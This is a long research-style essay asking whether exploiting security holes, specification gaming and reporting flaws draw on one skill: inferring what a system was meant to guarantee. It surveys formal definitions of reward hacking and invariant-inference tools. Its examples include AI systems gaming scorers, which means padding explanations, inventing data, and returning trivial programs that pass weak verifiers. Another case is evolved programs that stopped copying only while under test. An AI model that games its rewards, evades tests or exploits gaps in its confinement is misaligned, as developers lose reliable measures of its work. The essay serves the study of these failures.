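# Inferring what a system is meant to guarantee: one skill behind exploits, specification gaming and reports of flaws

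## Intended guarantees, enforced rules and the gap between them

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective in a way its makers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. AI models do similar things in training and in tests. Breaking into a system through a security hole begins with much the same discovery, that a program allows something its makers meant to prevent. People who look for such holes to report them make the same discovery, then tell the makers.

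In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He applies the word to break-ins, tax avoidance and misbehaving AI. This shared definition does not establish whether finding these hacks takes the same skill. The question matters because AI models increasingly find security holes. If one skill underlies exploits, specification gaming and reports of flaws, a model that gets better at finding security holes may also get better at noticing where its own reward, test or confinement falls short of what its makers wanted. It may also become a better source of warnings about such flaws.

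### From a tablet to a sandbox

*Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021), a study of how children find loopholes, opens with a father who tells his daughter to put her tablet down. She puts it on the table in front of her and goes on playing. The father wants her to stop playing. That is the *intended invariant*, a property that a system's makers want to hold at all times, whether or not they wrote it down or enforce it. His words, taken literally, require only that the tablet leave her hands. That is the *enforced rule*, which in a technical system means what the code, test or boundary actually checks or prevents. A *gap* is a case that the enforced rule permits but the intended invariant forbids, such as the tablet lying on the table with the game still running.

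A program's intended invariant can be hard to identify. In a 2017 keynote, the security researcher Dullien described programming as the imitation of an ideal machine. The programmer wants a machine that does one specific thing and nothing else, but has only a general-purpose computer, and so writes software to make the computer behave like that machine. The ideal machine has no bugs by definition, but the software imitating it may have many. For example, a clinic's booking system might be meant to show patients only their own appointments, while its code checks only that the visitor has logged in. This gap lets a logged-in patient see a stranger's appointments. Deliberately using the gap to read them is an *exploit*, which means using a gap in a security boundary to do what the makers meant the boundary to prevent.

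The clinic may never have written its intended rule down. *VulInstruct* (2025), a method for teaching language models to detect vulnerabilities, treats every vulnerability as a violation of some expectation about safe behaviour, and notes that developers rarely document these expectations. The method reconstructs them from past flaws by comparing flawed code with its repaired version and by looking for expectations that similar flaws in the same field have repeatedly violated.

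A reward, the score a learning system receives for its behavior, can fall short in the same way. In a Lego-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, but they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

The last case is the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Its intended invariant is that nothing the model does affects anything outside it. Its enforced rule is the set of restrictions the builders configured, and any route they overlooked is a gap. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, separate flawed rewards from environments whose constraints the designers left implicit. Designers can fix the first by changing what the agent earns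 credit for, and the second by fixing bugs or enforcing the missing constraint. They add that the distinction is fuzzy, because reward and environment specify the task jointly. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a borderline case in which the designers of a traffic-management task implicitly assume that the routing software has no security vulnerabilities, and a clever enough agent finds one. Using it would be both specification gaming and an exploit.

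### What a scorer checks

Much of the training of current language models works by trial and error. The model produces several answers to a task, and a *scorer* (a program or another model) gives each answer a number. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Specification gaming of these scores, especially during training, is called *reward hacking*, though researchers have several competing formal definitions of the term.

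The scorer's number stands in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the usual substitutes: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and automated tests for working code. Researchers hold back a fuller measure of the intended task to see how far the substitute differs from it. They call the imperfect score the *proxy reward* and the fuller measure the *gold reward*. In coding experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), the proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests and the gold reward came from the complete set.

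Outside such experiments, a gold reward is seldom available. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting that always has one. They trained a small language model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. For each of 124,416 possible situations, a program could compute exactly which facts had decided the outcome, so it could grade every explanation exactly. They then trained the model on deliberately worse scorers and found that the scores diverged from the exact grades.

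One of these scorers checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. It did no better than chance at picking the better of two explanations, because a good one and a bad one can name the same decision. Another checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them mattered. After 150 training steps, the model had started padding its explanations, citing eight facts in one case where only three had determined the decision. The score was 0.940, but true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Some gaps did not reduce quality. A scorer that did not distinguish between certain related facts still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and the model trained on it improved to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another.

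### A table of 100 records

A smaller example can be worked out by hand. A model must clean and return a table of 100 customer records, three of which are unreadable. The person who set the task wants a table they can rely on, but the scorer checks only whether 100 complete rows come back. It gives a reward of 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. The gold reward is one point for each row that is true to its source or marked as unreadable, zero for each missing row, and minus one for each invented row.

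| What the model does with the three records | Complete rows | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents plausible contents | 100 | 1 | 97 − 3 = 94 |
| Leaves them out | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Marks them unreadable and tells the user | 97 | 0 | 97 + 3 = 100 |

The proxy ranks the worst result first. It also errs in the opposite direction by giving no credit to the report, the result the user would most want. Nobody can exploit an error of this second kind. Schneier mentions a typo in the 2017 US tax law that classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with bills of $10,000 or more; no taxpayer could profit from it. In the table, though, the two errors together mean that the scorer rewards only inventing rows.

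Training makes this worse. Many training procedures compare each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose the model makes ten attempts, and the two with invented rows score 1 while the other eight score 0. The average is 0.2, so the two inventions are 0.8 above it and the other eight attempts are 0.2 below. The procedure therefore encourages inventing rows and discourages an honest report exactly as much as a silent omission. Once all ten attempts contain invented rows, every score equals the average, so the scores no longer change the model's behavior and it keeps inventing rows. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar effect with the scorer that checked only the verdict. In their experiment, 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal because every attempt already had the verdict right, regardless of the quality of its reasons.

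The example is artificial, but the reward is not unusual. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines training in which a model earns credit for declaring that a statement can be derived or that a program is correct, whether or not the declaration is true, although an honest alternative is also available. If the table's reward were repaired by counting rows marked "unreadable" as complete, a model could mark all 100 rows unreadable and collect full credit. Rewarding reports therefore creates a new enforced rule that can have gaps of its own.

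### Three abilities and a choice

A model that invents the three rows on purpose has inferred that the user intended the rows to be true, although nobody told it so. It has also predicted that the scorer enforces only a count of complete rows, and found a case where the intention and the rule differ, which is an unreadable record filled in with made-up contents.

A person or model can have one of these abilities without the others. A careful newcomer might know what a reliable table looks like without knowing that a check exists. After long training, a model might know exactly what passes the check but not what the table is for. Even a model that knows both might never notice the gap, because with 100 readable records, ordinary honest work gives the user what they want and also passes the check.

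Beigi and colleagues measure three components that closely match these: judging whether a solution really solves the task, recognising what the scorer checks, and reasoning about what it leaves unchecked. The match is not exact, because judging a finished solution to a clearly stated problem is probably easier than inferring a requirement that nobody stated. Beigi and colleagues call the combined capability "dual-use" because a model can use it to satisfy both the scorer and the task, or only the scorer.

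Finding a gap is separate from deciding what to do about it. A model that has found one can use it, avoid it and say nothing, or tell the people responsible, which is called *reporting*. Bridgers and colleagues make the same distinction for children, who still have to decide whether to comply after working out what a parent wants.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found that a language model can identify what a user means and still not act on it. They gave each model a stock of objects, told it to keep as many as it could while complying with the user, and had the user ask for "some". When asked separately what the user meant, both Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "more than one" every time, but Llama handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, whereas Claude gave more than one. Both models are now old,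 and the instructions supplied a motive that a model might lack elsewhere.

The usual terms for this distinction are *capability*, what a model can do when it tries, and *propensity*, what it tends to do unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines them in nearly those words. Inferring the intention, predicting the check and finding the gap are capabilities, while whether the model then uses the gap or reports it is a matter of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that a system can fail because a propensity distorts its decisions rather than because it lacks capability. The customer table shows how hard it is to tell which has happened, since a model that misread three smudged records can return the same table as one that knew they were illegible and filled them in. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European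 Union's code of practice for AI calls for developers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they identify risks.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The idea that exploiters, specification gamers and people who report flaws share one skill has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, they use the same skill and differ only in what they choose to do with the gap between intended guarantees and enforced rules. In the weak form, they share some components of skill and may differ in others.

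The strong form cannot be true of every system that games its objective. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it, regardless of what the model knew. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned the dungeon game NetHack from its score. Many stayed on the early levels killing monsters and neglected the quest that the score was supposed to encourage. The agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable"; they had found the gap by trial and error.

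In 2021 Schneier expected this to be true of AI in general, writing that AI would think outside the box because it would have no conception of the box. That no longer describes language models well. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces a progression from high-scoring behaviour that simple algorithms found by accident to cheating that looks deliberate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 404 of the 681 runs that involved reward hacking, the agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in their own writing. The strong form is at least possible for models of this kind.

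If one skill underlies all three activities, changing a model's incentives or instructions should be enough to make it report gaps instead of exploiting them, without reducing how many it finds. Practice at finding holes in programs should improve its ability to spot flaws in its own scorer by about as much, and disrupting the internal machinery that supports one activity should disrupt the others. Lasting mismatches would be evidence against a single skill. Examples would be a model that reliably finds gaps in other people's software but misses comparable ones in its own tests despite trying to find them, or a model that games a scorer but cannot work out what the scorer's makers wanted.

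Any steps needed beyond noticing a gap would also count against the strong form. An exploiter has to turn the gap into a working effect, which can be much harder than noticing it, and a reporter has to explain it so that someone else can confirm and fix it. The customer table example doesn't show this difficulty, because both steps there only require typing a few words.

The weak form, by contrast, is almost too easy to satisfy. Any two tasks a language model does will draw on reading and general reasoning, and a stronger model will tend to be better at both tasks. The weak form is informative only if the shared components are more specific than that. It would be supported if training in one component, such as inferring unwritten requirements, improved both the search for security holes and the recognition of a scorer's flaws by more than a general gain in ability can explain. If the two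 skills are unrelated among models of equal general ability, the weak form loses most of its interest.

Experiments that change one kind of knowledge at a time are the most useful here. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this for motives. It separates what a model believes the grader rewards from what it believes the developers want, and measures which belief affects its behaviour more. Propensity complicates any such test, because a model that notices a gap but chooses not to exploit it, or does not mention it, produces the same record as one that never noticed. An unexploited or unreported gap is therefore evidence against a shared skill only where there is reason to think the model was looking for gaps.

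## Theory: when finding a gap requires knowing what was intended

Researchers in reward learning and in computer security have each formally defined the gap between an intention and a rule. In reward learning, they compare the reward a designer wrote with the reward the designer wanted. In security, they compare a running program with the program its author had in mind. Identifying something as a gap requires this comparison, but a system can use a gap while knowing only the written reward or the running program.

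### Rewards that rank behaviour in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It concerns policies, a policy being a complete rule for how an agent acts. A reward function gives every policy a value J, the total reward that the policy earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there is some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

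J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The first reward ranks π′ above π, and the second ranks π above π′. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point. One proxy reward pays only for the attic, and another pays for the attic and the bedroom. Three of the robot's possible policies then have these values:

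| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy paying for the attic | Proxy paying for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy above the second, while the true reward does the opposite. The other proxy gives the two policies equal values, which doesn't count as a reversal. It also reverses no pair among the eight possible combinations of rooms, so it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can safely leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

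This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and nothing from the second proxy. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads earns 0.5 from both, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them values every policy the same. The result still holds if only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever reversing its ranking of two policies.

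Almost any realistic proxy therefore has gaps, but an agent may never reach them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that nobody needs to worry about. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on its proxy and do very well by human values, but it is very unlikely to learn how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

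Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a less strict definition that uses an ordinary policy as a benchmark. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the benchmark policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the benchmark on the true reward. In their traffic example, the true reward is a short total commute and the benchmark is typical human driving. A policy is reward hacking if it scores well on the proxy but makes commutes longer than they are with human drivers.

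Neither definition mentions what the agent knows. A reversal involves two rankings, and an agent can improve its position in one without consulting the other, but showing that a reversal has happened requires comparing both.

### When the simulation is wrong

An agent can also plan inside a *world model*, a learned simulation that predicts the results of each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition of Skalse and colleagues to such models. The reward now stays fixed, and the two rankings of policies come from the simulation and the real environment. A world model is exploitable if the two rankings place some pair of policies in opposite orders.

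Dharna and colleagues recount an example from 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and could extinguish fireballs as they formed, a trick that did not exist in the real game.

Exploitation of a world model is at least as hard to rule out as reward hacking. It is unavoidable on any set of policies that includes every small variation of some policy, unless the world model ranks all the policies as reality does, or either the model or reality values them all equally. A finite set of policies always allows a safe proxy reward but doesn't guarantee a safe world model. Any case of an exploitable world model can be rewritten as a case of hackable rewards, but the reverse is not always possible.

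A relaxed definition ignores small disagreements. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the simulation's predicted probabilities for a single step, and let ε be the size of disagreement that the designer will tolerate. The simulation and reality cannot then reverse a pair of policies by more than ε each, as long as the agent's effective planning horizon is no longer than

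H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a simulation error of 1% and a tolerance of one full step's reward, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold raises H only to 101 steps. Small errors compound, so a simulation that predicts each step very well can still lead to the wrong plan.

The Doom controller's trick exploits a gap between a simulation and the environment it simulates. An agent could find that gap by checking the simulation's predictions against experience, without inferring what a person wanted. Finding some flaws in training environments therefore takes a different skill from inferring intentions.

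### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent could learn about the intended reward from the written one. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward with lawns and dirt paths in mind. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered and her reward does not penalise, so it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

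Their proposal treats the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Writing w for a candidate intended reward, r for the written reward and M for the training environment, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | r, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

The left side is the probability that Alice intended w, given the reward she wrote and where she expected the robot to work. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. φ counts what a robot following r would typically encounter in training, such as squares of grass, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true goal. β measures how competent Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, so w gains support only if her actual choice serves it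 better than the alternatives would.

Suppose, for example, that Alice could have written only two rewards, one that leads the robot across no grass in training and one that leads it across two squares. She writes the first. If each square of grass is worth −1 to her and β is 1, the probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If she does not care about grass, it is 0.5. A robot that began with even odds should now put the probability that she dislikes grass at about 64%. It has learned nothing about lava, because neither reward would have led it onto lava in training, so her choice was equally likely whatever she thinks of lava.

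How the robot acts also depends on how it handles this uncertainty. Suppose crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and saves three points of travel. The crossing gains three points on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by the worst plausible intended reward, so it goes around. In their simulations this reduced both contact with lava and a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors that had agreed in training began to disagree. The robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised. The method performed less well when a classifier had to label the terrain first. The robot then had to infer the intended reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not simply proportional to the raw observations.

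The calculation identifies places where the written reward is weak evidence of the intended one, which are natural places to look for gaps. The formula doesn't require the robot to respect the intent it infers. The same probabilities could guide a cautious planner, or an agent looking for places where the written reward favors something the designer would hate. A robot could also use them to decide when to ask the designer a question, which would be close to reporting a possible flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key, partly because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

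This is the best theoretical support for a shared skill, but it depends on generous assumptions. The robot must know which environment the designer had in mind, and its list of candidate rewards must include something close to the true one. Designers' errors must also be unsystematic, which would not hold for a designer who habitually forgets the same kind of hazard.

### The machine the programmer meant to build

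In security, the counterpart of the intended reward is the ideal machine, which a real program imitates imperfectly. Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, defines this machine as a finite-state machine, which is a list of possible conditions and rules for moving between them.

Dullien sorts the computer's possible states into three groups. "Sane" states correspond to states of the intended machine. Transitory states are intermediate steps that always lead to an intended state before the program produces any output. All the rest are "weird" states, which have no counterpart in the intended machine. In the clinic's booking system, the computer is in a weird state if one patient's screen shows another patient's appointments, because the intended machine has no such state.

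Many weird states are harmless malfunctions. Security depends on specific guarantees about the intended machine, which Dullien calls security properties. His example is a small program that stores secrets and returns each one only to someone who gives its password. An attacker violates the program's security property by doing better than guessing. With 2³² possible passwords, an attacker who sends the program a thousand inputs should have at most about a one in 4.3 million chance of learning the secret.

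Dullien argues that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what a flawless version would have been. His account therefore makes intention part of the meaning of "exploit", much as the true reward is part of the meaning of "reward hacking". This doesn't mean the attacker must know the intention, since a computer can enter a weird state even if no one present could describe the intended machine.

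The same paper also shows that knowing the intention is not enough. Dullien describes two programs that imitate the same intended machine but organise their memory differently. He proves that one of them withstands an attacker who can corrupt its memory once, while the other does not. Because the intention is the same for both, an analyst also has to know what each program actually does to tell which one is secure against this attacker.

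### Beliefs that programmers leave in their code

In practice, the intended machine is rarely written down. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) recovered parts of it from the code itself, which they treated as evidence of what its programmers believed. If a program uses a value without checking that it exists, the programmer must have believed that it exists. If the same program checks a few lines earlier whether the value is missing, and carries on either way, the two beliefs conflict. At least one is wrong, and a tool can flag the conflict without determining which.

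Other beliefs are only probable. One operation following another once may be a coincidence, but if it happens 999 times out of 1,000, the programmers probably think the two belong together, and the one exception is probably a mistake. The tool ranks suspected errors by the strength of this evidence, so that people can start with the most credible and stop when too many turn out to be coincidences. Engler and colleagues found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD this way. Their tools also derived ten to a hundred times as many rules as the team had previously written by hand.

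Both this method and inverse reward design treat something a person wrote as evidence of what the person meant. But Engler's tools need far less, because they can find real errors from a list of local regularities, without a model of what the software is for. People still chose the general kinds of rule to look for, such as "this operation must accompany that one", and judged the results.

The method works only where the code is inconsistent. If every page of the clinic's system fails to check whose appointments it is displaying, no page deviates from the others. The scorer in the customer-table example is just as consistent, since it only counts complete rows. Finding either gap requires an idea, from outside the code, of what the system should do for patients or users.

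### Gaming without any idea of the purpose

The best-known case of a system that found a gap without any separate idea of what was intended is a boat-racing agent from 2016. Its developers trained it on the score in CoastRunners, a game where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

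To a person watching, the boat seems to have abandoned the race, but the agent's training signal contained only points. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make a hard task easier to learn. These rewards can change which policy is best, and an agent that simply follows them will find the new best policy without any information about the old one.

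Evolutionary search, which varies candidates at random and keeps the high scorers, gives even clearer cases because it contains no model of anything. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal. One highly rated circuit turned out to be a radio. It picked up and amplified waves from nearby computers, and these signals were stable enough to score well over the two milliseconds that the test measured. The researchers had never considered the lab's background radio waves part of the task, so a list of their intentions would not have pointed to this solution.

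Blind search can produce something that looks like deliberate deception. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, Wilke and colleagues (2001) wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied faster than its parent, but copying rates still rose. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs and to resume after the test.

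The case most directly relevant to the link between security work and gaming comes from Samvelyan and colleagues (2024), who built an automated search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found such prompts, but it also found prompts that led the second model to label safe answers as unsafe. Because the search kept prompts based on their scores, it could not distinguish the flaws it was supposed to find from the flaw in its own test, so finding both does not demonstrate the shared skill.

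Human attackers usually have some idea of what a system is meant to prevent, but they may need to know only what it actually enforces. Someone who wants to read a stranger's appointments only has to discover that the clinic's system will display them, whether or not the clinic meant to prevent this. Attackers can often infer the intention anyway, because people generally protect what others want to take, such as medical records and money. It is harder to infer a technical guarantee deep inside a program, whose importance may be obvious only to someone who knows what the rest of the program relies on.

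### What knowing the intention adds

Understanding what was intended can still make the search much shorter. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 kinds of request and mishandles two of them. Finding the first faulty one by trying them in random order takes about 3,300 attempts on average. If understanding what the system should protect narrows the candidates to 50, including both faulty ones, the average falls to 17. Narrowing the search matters much more for a system that gets only a few attempts, or works where each failure is visible, than for the boat-racing agent, which could practise in a simulator for as long as its developers liked.

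A search guided by intentions will miss gaps that nobody would associate with those intentions, such as Bird and Layzell's radio. Knowing the enforced rule can also narrow a search, even for someone who doesn't know the intention. For example, a reader who notices that one part of a program lacks a check found in all the other parts has a short list of places to look.

Dharna and colleagues argue that language models "supercharge" specification gaming because they understand human norms and expectations. Their evidence includes work by Klissarov and colleagues (2024), who used a language model's judgement of what counts as progress to reward an agent playing NetHack. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, until another creature took on the Oracle's appearance and the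 success check accepted it. The agent was recorded as succeeding in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search more powerful.

That is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the intention. The language model contributed a sense of progress in the game, which could help any search reach more unusual situations. A Minecraft experiment by Baker and colleagues (2022), from the same collection, suggests that knowing the intended route can instead keep an agent away from a gap, by letting it earn reward sooner through legitimate play. An agent that had learned from a broad range of human play went on to exploit a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. A version trained on the opening minutes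 of human games, where players craft basic tools correctly, did not. Dharna and colleagues chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Beigi and colleagues directly measured how a model's knowledge of its scorer grows during training.

Reporting a flaw depends more on knowing what was intended than exploiting it does, because a report has to state what should have happened as well as what did. The boat-racing agent could in principle have logged every circle it made, but a reader who didn't know what the designers intended would have taken the log as a record of a successful strategy. Engler's tools can flag errors with very little information about what was intended, because they look for pieces of code that cannot both be right. Such a warning is sometimes all a developer needs, but someone who knows what the code is for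 must still explain the flaw and decide which piece to change.

A system can exploit a gap without inferring what was intended, and inferring the intention is not enough to find a gap. The strong form of the shared-skill claim therefore fails as a general rule. Rewarding the boat-racing agent for reports instead of points would not have been enough to produce them, because the agent had nothing to report. The strong form could still hold for systems that already represent both what a rule enforces and what it was meant to achieve, but theory cannot establish whether current language models do.

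The weak form of the claim survives, and the formal accounts make it more specific than a general appeal to reasoning ability. Exploitation, gaming and reporting can all involve comparing a description of what a system's makers wanted with a description of what it does, but they need each description to different degrees. Teaching a model more about a system's purpose should improve its reports more than its exploits, particularly when it can make many attempts. Teaching it only what a scorer checks could make it much better at gaming the scorer but no better at explaining what is wrong.

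## Capability tests: recovering program rules and escaping sandboxes

Researchers have mostly used separate experiments to measure how well a tool or model works out what a program should always do and how well a model gets through a flawed boundary. In both kinds of experiment, the model is told to try, so the results mainly reflect capability, though a model that refuses or gives up early also scores badly.

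### Invariants from program runs

Daikon, a widely used tool for inferring invariants, examines what a program does when it runs, whereas the tools that Engler and colleagues built look for programmers' beliefs in the program's text. *Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* describes how Daikon works. Daikon adds code that records the values of chosen variables, then runs the program's tests. It generates candidate rules for those variables from a fixed list of possible relationships, such as one variable always equalling another. It then discards every candidate that the recorded values contradict and reports the rest as likely invariants.

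*DesCert* (2022) gives the example of a stack, a list whose items a program adds and removes at one end. Daikon can infer that the list's storage always exists and that the number marking the top item never falls below −1. These rules are correct, but other rules it infers may hold only in the runs it analyzed.

Suppose the tests for the clinic's booking system log in twenty patients, each of whom opens only their own appointments. The visitor's number and the appointment owner's number match every time, so Daikon could report that they are always equal. That is the intended invariant, and the gap is that the code does not enforce it. If all twenty patients have numbers below 500, Daikon could report that as a rule too, and the recorded values alone do not show which rule matters. If one test has a patient open a stranger's appointments, the system will allow it, and Daikon will discard the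 correct rule.

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaced the fixed list with a language model that reads the code and proposes rules. The program's tests still eliminate the rules that fail. Two reviewers judged 50 surviving rules from this tool and 50 from Daikon, without knowing which tool had produced each rule. They checked whether each rule followed from the program's logic and the programmer's expressed intent, and rejected 9 of the language model's rules (18%) and 38 of Daikon's (76%). The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and old by current standards.

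Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the rules could reveal real bugs. They gave both tools the faulty version of a program, left out the tests that exposed the fault, and collected the rules that survived. A rule counted as exposing the bug if the omitted tests broke it and the repaired program never did. In one case, a statistical function should never return a negative number, but a rounding error made it return about −0.000000000000007. Both tools had inferred from the faulty program that the result is never negative.

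This comes close to measuring how well a tool recovers an intended invariant from code that violates it. The language model's rules exposed 9 of 25 bugs and Daikon's exposed 4. However, five of the nine came from one project. On the other four projects, the language model's rules exposed 4 bugs and Daikon's exposed 3. The evidence that the language model proposes more sensible rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that its rules catch more bugs.

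### Stating what a program should do

Other experiments use *loop invariants*, which are rules that hold each time a program repeats a step. If a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n, the running total after i steps is always i(i + 1)/2. That rule can be used to prove that the final answer is n(n + 1)/2. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti and Jalote, 2025) had three of OpenAI's early reasoning models propose such rules, while a solver checked each proposal and returned a counterexample to any that failed. Together they solved all 133 tasks in a standard benchmark, usually within one or two proposals, compared with a previous best of 107. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built a larger benchmark of 866 tasks and tested nine models on it. Further training and sampling several proposals both improved the results.

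Both benchmarks give the model the program's goal, so it only has to find a rule that connects the code to that goal. Having the model write the goal itself is a closer test of inferring intentions. A *formal specification* is a statement in logic of what counts as a correct output for each input. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a description and a working program for each of 164 short exercises, and had them write the specifications in the language of Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

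One exercise is to sort every third number in a list and leave the others where they are. A full specification has three conditions: the output contains the same numbers as the input, the other positions keep their values, and every third number is in increasing order. Without the first condition, a program could replace every third number with zero and still meet the other two.

Yang and colleagues scored each specification by testing it on examples. A model had to prove that the specification accepted every correct output, with an average of about 756 examples per exercise. The specification failed if the model could prove that any of ten wrong outputs also satisfied it.

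| Model that wrote the specifications | Valid syntax | Passed every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% |

These low scores are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the exercises. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for every row. When Yang and colleagues gave it specifications written by human experts, it completed the proofs for all the correct examples on only 50 of the 164 exercises. It managed 46 with its own specifications, which is close to the most its skill at writing proofs allowed. Across the models, the most common failure was writing invalid Rocq rather than choosing the wrong behaviour. The exercises were also short and came with a description, so the models had little to infer about what each program was meant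 to do.

Faulty code makes the task harder. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for programs containing errors. Only about a quarter of these programs received a specification that was both valid and consistent with the requirement. Some specifications accepted the faulty program, either because they were too weak or because the faulty code had misled the model. Misleading code accounted for more than half of these cases for all three models tested, and 82% for GPT-5.5. A misled model mistakes the rule the code enforces for the intended one, which hides the difference between them. Such cases were much less common than specifications that the faulty program failed, but they matter most for finding holes. A reader who assumes the clinic's code shows what the clinic intends will conclude that any logged-in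 patient may see any appointment.

Models also write rules that are true but useless. In an example from *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), a model writes the rule that a list contains at least zero items. Correct and faulty programs both satisfy this rule, so checking it doesn't distinguish them.

### Correct proofs of weak specifications

A weak specification becomes a problem for training when it is used to score the model's output. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks whether a program meets its specification. The model earned full reward if the verifier accepted its program and partial reward if the program only compiled. Average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

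Tan then read some of the programs. One task was a packing puzzle, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program returned zero for every input, and the verifier correctly accepted it. Another task was to calculate an area of farmland. Its specification included a helper function that already calculated the answer, so the model's program just called that function.

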